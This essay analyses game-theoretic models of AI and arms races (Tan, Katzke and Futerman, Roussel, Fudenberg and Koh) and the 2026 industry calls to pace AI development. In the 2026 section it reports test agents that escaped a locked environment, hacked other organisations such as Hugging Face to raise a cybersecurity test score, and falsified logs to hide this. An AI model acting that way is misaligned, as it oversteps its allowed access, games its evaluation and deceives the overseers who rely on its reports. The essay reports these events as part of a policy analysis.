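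Five of ten groups reached the target, compared with one of ten in Milinski's 50% version. The incentives had changed, though other differences between the experiments may also have contributed. The first €6 was gone whatever players did, so it was now worth carrying on. Players who contributed until their group reached the target would have €20 for certain, while those who gave up could expect only €17.

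In the unequal version, the computer took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. That left the rich players with €40 each and the poor with €28. The group's surplus from reaching the target was €18, the same as in the equal version, but only two of ten groups succeeded.

The group had to decide how to share the remaining cost. If everyone paid another €14, the rich would end up with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor would also average €14 if nobody paid anything more, so the rich would get the whole surplus. Under the Nash solution, the rich would pay €17 and the poor €11, and everyone would gain €3.

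In successful groups, rich and poor players had each contributed about €20 by the end of the game, counting the computer's payments, and had about €20 left. The rich gained certainty, but on average they ended up with no more than if nobody had paid, so essentially the whole surplus from cooperating went to the poor.

What the rich did early on also mattered. In the first round in which players could choose, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich said the rich should have paid more.

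Weaker parties can't count on stronger ones to be generous. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that poor players contributed disproportionately in the same kind of game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, in which players started with €20 to €60, also found that inequality led to an unfair division of effort.

Tavoni and colleagues let some groups announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay. The pledges were not binding, but seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. Only two unequal groups had succeeded without pledges, but the improvement falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt about the game's progress, although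 committed free riders took no notice.

Barrett and Dannenberg's players could make pledges too, but most broke them beyond the dividing line. When the trigger is that uncertain, a player does better by keeping their money, even if they trust everyone else completely. In Tavoni's game, by contrast, a player who trusts the others to pay their share does better by paying too.

### Bargaining with something to fall back on

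In all of these games, players decide how much to give up for the group. In two-person bargaining experiments, the players instead have to agree on a division, and researchers can set exactly what each person gets if they fail to agree.

People respond only about half as much as theory predicts to changes in these no-agreement payoffs, and this finding is fairly robust. Anbarci and Feltovich found it both when subjects could bargain freely and when each named a demand, with both demands met only if they were compatible. The effect persisted when subjects gained experience and when the stakes were moderately larger. A simple model in which people also care about what the other person gets can explain it, but risk aversion can't.

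This sense of fairness could make a safe race harder to settle. In the earlier example, two powers had 70/30 odds of winning 100 units. If each extra point in a party's no-agreement payoff adds only a quarter of a point to its share, the expected split in a safe race is 60/40, which the leader would refuse because it expects 70 from racing. With a 15% chance of losing everything, the split would be 58.5/41.5, and the leader would still expect 59.5 from racing. The leader would prefer the deal only when the danger exceeds about 17%. At 50%, it would get 55 from the deal and expect 35 without one. Real negotiators would probably adjust their ideas of fairness before letting such a deal collapse, but the example suggests that danger can make the leader willing to accept a division that people consider fair.

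Camerer, Nave and Smith (2018), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, tested whether people reach agreement more often when there is more money to divide. In each round, two people had ten seconds to divide a sum of $1 to $6. Only one of them knew the amount, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The 110 subjects played 120 rounds each.

| Sum to divide | Rounds that ended in a deal | Informed player's average share in a deal | Uninformed player's average share in a deal |
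|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 42% | $0.37 | $0.63 |
| $2 | 48% | $0.95 | $1.05 |
| $3 | 54% | $1.56 | $1.44 |
| $4 | 69% | $2.23 | $1.77 |
| $5 | 73% | $3.07 | $1.93 |
| $6 | 81% | $3.87 | $2.13 |

So a larger surplus made agreement more likely, as in the overconfidence experiment described earlier, but most of the extra money went to the person who knew how much there was. Although breakdowns became rarer, the average loss from them rose from $0.58 a round when the sum was $1 to $1.16 when it was $6. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of bargaining again in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments* and report that their findings replicate earlier results.

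Breakdowns are common with small sums because the uninformed player has to guard against lies. Suppose the sum is either $2 or $6, and the players evenly split whatever amount the informed player reports. An informed player with $6 gets $3 by telling the truth, but could claim there is only $2, hand over $1 and keep $5. If a claim of $2 leads to a deal only 60% of the time, lying also earns $3 on average, so it brings no advantage. But honest players with $2 then fail to get a deal 40% of the time.

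How the surplus grows therefore matters. If every possible sum doubled, the theory would predict just as many breakdowns, because the temptation to lie would double too. If both players knew that $5 had been added to every possible sum, it would be efficient for them to agree every time. The same distinction mattered in the take-it-or-leave-it model of war.

Real people would still sometimes fail to agree. The theory allowed for an equilibrium with no breakdowns at $4 or more, yet 19% of bargains failed at $6. In older experiments where theory predicted no disagreement, 10% to 20% of bargains failed, often because each side insisted on the idea of an equal split that suited it better.

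People also tend to wait before agreeing. In the experiment by Camerer and colleagues, more than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. Waiting is sensible when everyone can see how much time is left, but dangerous when a disaster could come at any time.

### What a rival would change

The subjects in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players couldn't lose their own money, because each had an extra €20 set aside to cover the loss. Governments might be far more careful with their countries' survival than students are with €15. On the other hand, those students played five practice rounds before the real game, and governments can't have a trial run of a catastrophe that ends everything.

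A more serious difference is that players in the group experiments can't use another player's restraint to take money from that player. In an arms race or an AI race, a party that holds back may also give its rival a lead. Suppose Barrett and Dannenberg's players could each win €1 from the others for every expensive chip they didn't buy. The group would gain as much from cooperating as before, since the winnings only move between players. But leaving out a chip would now benefit a player by €1.95 instead of €0.95, and cooperation would become irrational once the range was more than about 7.7 chips wide. Players who needed exactly 150 chips would still have reason to cooperate, but players who needed between 145 and 155 would not, even though four groups with that range made themselves completely safe in the real experiment.

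## The race to superintelligence that greater danger may not stop

In a 2011 outline of a paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong argued that a treaty on advanced AI could be worth more to states than any treaty on nuclear weapons, but harder to agree on. They were thinking of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up enormously.

The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs between 1945 and 1964, and the later ones could still protect themselves. In an intelligence explosion, a state only months behind the leader might have technology many generations older, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. Building superintelligence would also be dangerous in itself. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations suggested this was extremely unlikely. Nuclear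 history therefore provides little evidence about whether a government would give up a decisive weapon because developing it might kill everyone.

On the other hand, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspections would have to be very intrusive. A state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might also be too strong to punish afterwards. Shulman and Armstrong expected the most optimistic or careless states to take the lead, which would put pressure on everyone else.

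### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of that pressure. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

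Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, and one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the trailing team can win only by going below s − 0.2. It would then get almost s − 0.2 on average, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. Undercutting is better for it whenever s is above 0.2/e, so the leader has to cut its safety to that level. The leader's AI then has a 20% chance of being safe if enmity is 1, and a 40% chance if enmity is 0.5.

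The teams would be safer if they knew less. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Disaster when μ = 1 | Disaster when μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 50% | 0 |
| Only its own ability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so do two teams that know they are close in ability. A higher μ makes the race safer because winning then depends more on ability and less on cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When μ is 1 and no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

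This is a useful warning against assuming that openness will calm a race, but the teams in the model can respond to what they learn only by speeding up or slowing down. Real governments could use the same information to check that a rival was keeping an agreement. Even in the model, openness sometimes helps. When μ is 1 and enmity is only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know everything and 56% if each knows only its own ability.

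A worse disaster also makes this race safer, although the paper doesn't put it that way. The paper's scale always sets success at 1 and disaster at 0, so making disaster worse has the same effect as reducing enmity (e). Suppose that, before rescaling, success is worth 100 and losing to a rival is worth 0. If disaster is also worth 0, e is 1. If disaster is worth −100, losing falls halfway between disaster and success, so e is 0.5. With a μ of 1 and full information, this change lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Each team becomes more careful because it can make its own AI safer.

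### How the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that greater danger doesn't slow the race at all. In its model, two states are developing AGI, and the race ends when one deploys it. The system is aligned, meaning it does what its makers intend, with probability π. This probability rises with time spent on safety research, but at any given moment it is the same whichever state deploys.

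If the system is aligned, it produces a prize of V. The follower gets a fraction S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. If it is misaligned, both states lose D. Only the leader pays the cost of deployment, I. Their average payoffs are:

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and the state prefers to lead whenever

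V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 50%, and the loser gets no share of the prize. Each state would rather lead than follow once the prize exceeds 10/0.5, or 20, no matter how bad ruin would be. But if the harm from ruin, D, is 100, deployment has positive value for the leader only when the prize exceeds (10 + 50)/0.5, or 120. If D is 200, the prize must exceed 220.

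Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys despite expecting to lose by it. Doubling D widens the region from 100 units to 200. (The paper's third proposition writes this with the sign reversed. It subtracts the upper limit from the lower one and claims that the result increases with D, when it actually decreases. The region still gets wider.)

Counting both states' losses makes deployment look even worse. If D is 100, their combined payoff is positive only when the prize exceeds 220, and if D is 200, the prize must exceed 420. A leader that waited until deployment was worthwhile for itself would still deploy too early for the two states together.

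Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state that does not attack normally survives, so the danger affects only the option to attack. With the same numbers, it would attack only for a prize above 120 when D is 100, and above 220 when D is 200.

The danger can even speed up an AI race if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state puts the chance of alignment at 50% if it deploys and 40% if its rival does. If the loss from ruin, D, is 100, deploying first reduces the state's expected loss by 10, which covers the cost of deployment. The state would then deploy however small the prize. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning among AI company leaders who say they must stay at the frontier to keep AI safe.

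The argument also works in reverse, which weakens the claim that the size of the danger doesn't matter. A state that put its own chance of alignment at 40% and its rival's at 50% would need a prize of 50 to race when D was 100, and a prize of 75 when D was 200. The danger cancels out completely only if both states are equally likely to cause ruin.

### If neither side deploys

In Tan's comparison, each state either deploys or lets its rival deploy. A third possibility is that neither deploys. Suppose the prize is 60 and D is 100. The leader gets 30 − 50 − 10, or −30, and the follower gets −50. If neither deploys, both get zero, so both would prefer an agreement not to deploy.

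If each state is equally likely to be first, each has an expected payoff of −40 without an agreement, and the surplus from agreeing is 80. When D is 200, the leader gets −80 and the follower −100, and the surplus is 180. The greater danger makes an agreement much more valuable, but states still race without one.

(In Tan's equilibrium, the prize would never get as high as 60. Each state would try to move just before the other, so one of them would deploy as soon as the prize reached 20. Both would then get −50, which makes the case for an agreement even stronger.)

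The same payoffs show how easy it would be to keep an agreement. Suppose each state decides whether to deploy without knowing the other's decision, and each has a 50% chance of being first if both try.

| Prize when D = 100 | Prize when D = 200 | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Below 20 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 20 to 120 | 20 to 220 | Hold back | Deploy |
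| Above 120 | Above 220 | Deploy | Deploy |

The middle row describes a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and deploys only if it expects the other to. The bottom row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by deploying regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither deployed. It stops being one when the prize is large enough to make deployment worthwhile for the two states together.

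The middle row is also exactly Tan's suicide region. Here, two states without an agreement would deploy at a loss, but an agreement would hold without punishment because neither state would gain by deploying alone. At a prize of 160, raising D from 100 to 200 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The widening of this region, which Tan presents as bad news, therefore helps anyone trying to negotiate a treaty.

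### How much trust a treaty needs

Tan differs from the more hopeful writers mainly in assuming that a state's rival will deploy regardless of what the state does. Tan states this assumption openly, arguing that the race has already begun and acceleration is now the default.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the rival's behaviour is less certain. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China could control it. The United States therefore builds one, because doing so lowers the chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%.

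Greater danger would change that decision. The United States would hold back if it thought that building carried a 25% chance of disaster, or if an agreement reduced the chance of China building to 5%. But if the United States were certain that China would build, it would go ahead even with a 99% chance of disaster. This is essentially Tan's result, and it comes from the certainty about China.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence also gives reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that thought it was losing might attack the data centres before the project was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, the United States would not keep its lead. Losing control of such a powerful system would also be especially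 dangerous, and the few people who controlled it could use it to seize power at home.

A coup differs from the other dangers because it could ruin the prize even for a country that won the race with an aligned system. In Tan's terms, it lowers V instead of raising D. A government that took this risk seriously would have less reason to break a treaty.

To illustrate the trust dilemma, Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other state 0. (Read in the usual way, the paper's table swaps these two payoffs, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the other state did.) A state that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q can expect 10q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Cooperating is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11%.

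By the same calculation, with Tan's prize of 60 and a D of 100, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will too. If D is 200, the threshold falls to about 11%. Tan expects a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, to do little to slow the race, since it would mostly raise estimates of D. That may be right if neither side trusts the other at all, but if they have a little trust, higher estimates of D could make it enough for both to hold back.

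*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for telling the two games apart. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, and the only alternative to building is that nobody builds, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below 1/(1 + k). If doom is as bad as winning is good, a state prefers mutual restraint to building alone only when the chance of doom exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

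The rule doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival. This is a good answer to people who justify racing purely by fear of the other side, because that fear gives a state no reason to build if the other side holds back. But the worse it would be to lose, the more trust a state needs. In the example with a prize of 60 and a D of 100, suppose a state's payoff from losing to an aligned rival is −60 instead of 0. The state then needs about a 45% chance that its rival will hold back, up from 25%. Two governments terrified of each other could both want a treaty and still not trust each other enough to comply.

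Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide the missing trust. A superintelligence project would probably need enormous data centres, which would be visible to satellites. Auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on chips could provide more evidence. Shulman and Armstrong wrote before AI training required facilities on this scale, so their pessimism about verification is partly out of date. But Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project easier to hide.

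They also expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. This seems too optimistic if companies move towards superintelligence by improving the general-purpose systems they already sell. Inspectors would then have to decide when an ordinary product had become too capable, and the two governments could easily disagree.

### When only the trailing side races

A state may also be able to choose between careful and reckless development. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. In the model, exactly one of them will develop it. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived downside of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate. If the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation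 becomes more stable.

Countries that cooperate here still develop AGI, but more safely. A country that accelerates adds to the total risk rather than replacing its rival's. The model also assumes that both countries see the same risks and benefits, which makes agreement look easier than it would be between a frightened government and a confident one. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly suggests that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

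Roussel and colleagues allow one state to be ahead. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses removes that risk from its own system but becomes less likely to win. They find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because racing isn't worth the danger.
- Both race, because each fears the other's lead more than it fears catastrophe.
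- Each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses and the trailing state races.

The thresholds between these situations follow from their formulas. Suppose the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1 in the model). Two evenly matched states race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the outcome depends on trust, and above that each state pauses whatever the other does. The lower threshold falls to about 0.8 if the technology is more uncertain (σ = 0.2), or if the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning. Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms has a similar middle range, in which both racing and pacing are equilibria.

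The fourth situation can arise only when one side is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused or both raced, and a safe win is worth 100. The next table shows the outcome without an agreement for three levels of danger. It also shows how the Nash solution, which is not in the paper, would divide the 100 units under a treaty in which both states pause.

| Loss from a catastrophe | What happens without a treaty | No-agreement payoffs (leader/trailing state) | Surplus | Nash split (leader/trailing state) |
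|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Both race | 60/−5 | 45 | 82/18 |
| 200 | Only the trailing state races | 51/21 | 28 | 65/35 |
| 400 | Both pause | 88/12 | 0 | 88/12 |

When a catastrophe would mean a loss of 200, the leader pauses even though the other state is racing. Pausing reduces the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to just under 6%. Racing raises the trailing state's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. That state can expect a payoff of about 21 from racing and only 12 from pausing, so it races.

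The trailing state cares as much about catastrophe as the leader does. It takes the risk because it has much less to lose, and the leader's caution makes the risk more attractive. As a result, the trailing state's share under a treaty rises from 18 to 35. The leader could reasonably object that its own caution reduces its share.

If the danger doubles again, the trailing state no longer gains by racing, so it loses its bargaining advantage. Both states then pause without a treaty, and the surplus falls to zero because a treaty would require nothing more of them. In this example, greater danger helps the trailing state only up to a point, and it makes an agreement less valuable.

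These results depend on the model's generous assumptions that a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, and that what it builds will be perfectly safe. Such a pause is closer to a careful race than to a real moratorium. If even careful development carried a risk, pausing would protect the leader less. The states also choose only once, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. A leader that could see its rival racing might resume its own project, which would make the gamble less attractive.

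Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see catastrophe as more damaging, which would make a pause more plausible. They cite the 2023 declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the network of AI safety institutes that ten countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. These steps show that governments took some interest in the danger, but they are weak evidence that any government would give up the lead in AI, which is a far greater sacrifice than signing a declaration or funding an institute.

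### Making it less valuable to be first

If states can't simply agree to hold back, they could change the payoffs from leading and following. Tan considers requiring a developer to deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The developer would lose the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Since only the leader would pay, the cost wouldn't cancel out when a state compares leading with following.

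Tan calculates that the deposit must be twice D to make the leader wait until deployment benefits the two states together. In the earlier example, where D is 100, that would be 200. But the paper's text doesn't match its formula. In the text, the leader loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate, while in the formula it loses the deposit only if the system is misaligned. If forfeiture were certain, as in the text, a deposit of 100 would be enough.

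Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still help. They might work for a company under a national regulator, but it's hard to see who could hold a deposit from the United States or China and refuse to give it back.

Monitoring, such as inspections, would help while both sides were far from AGI, because a leader that could see its rival was years behind would have time for safety research. But it could make the end of the race more dangerous. Tan warns that a trailing state that saw the leader was close to AGI might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

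To remove that temptation, Tan suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. The share needed to close the suicide region is

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With a D of 100, this comes to 50/110, or about 45%. Neither state would then rush to deploy until the prize reached 220, the point at which deployment benefits them jointly. If D is 200, the share rises to about 48%, and it approaches half as the danger grows. This is the only place in the model where greater danger leads to a more equal division, and it does so only because somebody has chosen the share to prevent a race.

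If the loser gets a smaller share of 20%, the suicide region is slightly wider than with no sharing, at about 117 units instead of 100. The states still race once the prize exceeds about 33, but the leader keeps less of the prize, so deployment isn't worthwhile for it until the prize reaches 150.

The loser also has to believe that it will receive its share. Tan assumes that the first state to deploy an aligned AGI would dominate its rival completely, so the loser's share starts at zero. But a state with that much power could keep the 45% promised to the loser. The promise would be more credible if the loser stayed strong enough to enforce it, as in Forethought's plan for sharing the resources of space, but the race would then be less urgent.

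## AI companies and the calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a locked environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide their actions. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also broken into a government health data portal.

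The July attack was the kind of warning shot that Tan expected to do little to slow a race between states. The leading AI companies did react, but they promised much more than they agreed on.

### What the companies promised

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

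The AI workers who signed the open letter weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI backed the letter in similar terms, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

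Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises his two reasons. AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He warned that within six to 12 months such agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought even an extra year or two for safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

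Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, the same access as employees so they could check that the company followed its own safety rules. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide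 slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

The promise to admit evaluators was the most concrete of these, and it doesn't limit anyone's speed.

### What they did alone

Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In August, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites.

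Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect because the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Without one, a company that pauses to fix problems can't count on its rivals not to pull ahead.

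On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if security work fell behind. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, however, and Amodei expected it to make up for some of the lost time.

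These pauses are better evidence than public statements because the companies lost time by pausing. But a company that can't contain its own agents has good reason to stop and fix the problem whatever its rivals do, so the pauses are little evidence of whether rivals can restrain each other. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same.

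### Why no joint limit followed

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, describes four ways for AI developers to pause when their models fail safety tests. They could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could agree with each other to pause under certain conditions. They could hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any company's model failed. Or the law could require them to pause. The pauses of 2026 were all voluntary.

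Competition law is one obstacle to going further. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese edition of the same article, explains that authorities might treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

Amodei's second essay therefore proposes principles for a federal law, including compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself and on the development of the most powerful models. For an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. A regulator could extend that period.

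Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal a few hours later. They want a flexible cap on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. To move up a level, a company would have to prove it had reliable safeguards against the dangers of that level. They suggest measuring a model's ability partly by how accurately it predicts text. Pachocki concedes that companies calculate this measure differently, which makes their models hard to compare. A cap that each company measures for itself would do little to reassure its rivals. OpenAI also didn't explain what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

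### When profit is enough to slow a race

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model of two AI firms, introduced earlier, partly to answer whether companies could slow down without a law or a formal agreement. The firms in the model care only about profit.

Safety work advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. In the simplest version, once either firm's system gets ahead of safety work, the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits is a constant λ per year, which economists call the hazard.

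A year of progress at top speed raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If both firms race, their profits therefore grow at α − β a year. If both keep pace with safety work, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they avoid the hazard. A constant risk of losing everything reduces the value of future profits by as much as an equal cut in their growth rate, so pacing together is better than racing together when

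λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose α is 6% and β is 4%, so that profits grow by 2% a year in a race. If safety work advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), pacing lowers that growth by 1 percentage point, which is worthwhile if the hazard is above 1%. If g is 0.8, pacing lowers growth by only 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is above 0.4%.

Even these low thresholds allow a large cumulative risk. With g at 0.5, the two firms would still race at a hazard of 0.9% a year, which adds up to about a 36% chance of disaster over 50 years. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also took society's losses into account.

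Two firms may not slow down even when doing so would be more profitable for both. The danger depends on the more advanced firm, so if the firms are level and only one slows down, the other takes the lead and the danger remains. A firm that is already ahead can remove the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up.

Suppose the rival will race whatever happens. A leader that keeps pace with safety work then gives up (1 − g)α of growth a year to avoid the hazard. The rival's progress costs it β either way, so β drops out of the comparison. The leader will therefore keep racing unless

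λ > (1 − g)α

The two conditions divide the possible levels of danger into three ranges. The table uses an α of 6% and a β of 4%.

| Speed of safety work (g) | Only racing is an equilibrium | Both racing and pacing are equilibria | Only pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 1% a year | 1% to 3% | Above 3% |
| 0.8 | Below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.2% | Above 1.2% |

The middle range, in which both firms would gain by pacing together but could still end up racing, has a width of (1 − g)β. It widens as each firm loses more from its rival's progress.

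In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3448, relative to its current rate of profit, if it races at once. If it slows down until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway, it gets 0.3396, or about 1.5% less. By the same formulas, it would get about 0.370 if its rival slowed down too. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is more than about 17%.

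Greater danger can stop a race in this model because the firms can respond to each other. It can't in Tan's model, where each state assumes that its rival will deploy no matter what the state itself does. In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other races. The threat is believable because racing is also an equilibrium.

The firms may still race if they start out too far ahead of safety work. Their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so they bear that risk while safety work catches up. If the firms are level, discount future profits by 5% a year, and face a hazard of 2%, with g at 0.5, they would wait up to about nine years, but would race if catching up would take longer. At a hazard of 4%, they would wait up to about 16 years.

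Amodei says that safety work has fallen behind. If so, level firms in the model would either stop completely until it caught up or race at full speed. The companies did something in between, pausing for a few weeks while research continued in the background. We can't infer from this how dangerous they think AI is, since two firms that both wanted to pace might still race because they didn't trust each other. Anthropic also moved engineers to safety work, so it tried to raise g as well as slow its own progress, which the model doesn't allow.

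### Progress that rivals can't see

AI companies can use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens if a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time L. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices, which gives it a lasting advantage.

With the same figures and a 2% hazard, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 16 years, so secrecy would hardly matter. But if the hazard is 1.1%, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit falls to about 15 months. The AI industry changes much faster than these figures imply. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limits would fall to about 19 months and under seven weeks. Secrecy can't undermine pacing when the hazard is above the upper threshold, because a firm would want to pace even if its rival were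 racing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. This is a good argument for Amodei's first step. He wants the evaluators to check safety practices and report incidents, but to reassure rivals they would also have to disclose how quickly a company's unreleased models were improving, which the company might regard as a trade secret.

Delaying a model's release can also make this problem worse. If the company keeps developing the model internally, its rivals know less about its progress.

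The model assumes that a system becomes dangerous only when a firm deploys it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If unreleased systems are dangerous too, a firm that races in secret exposes its rival to a risk the rival does not know about. Secret racing is also less tempting, because the firm takes on the risk before it earns any profit.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

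Some critics suspect the biggest companies want rules mainly to keep out competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that suited it. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz.

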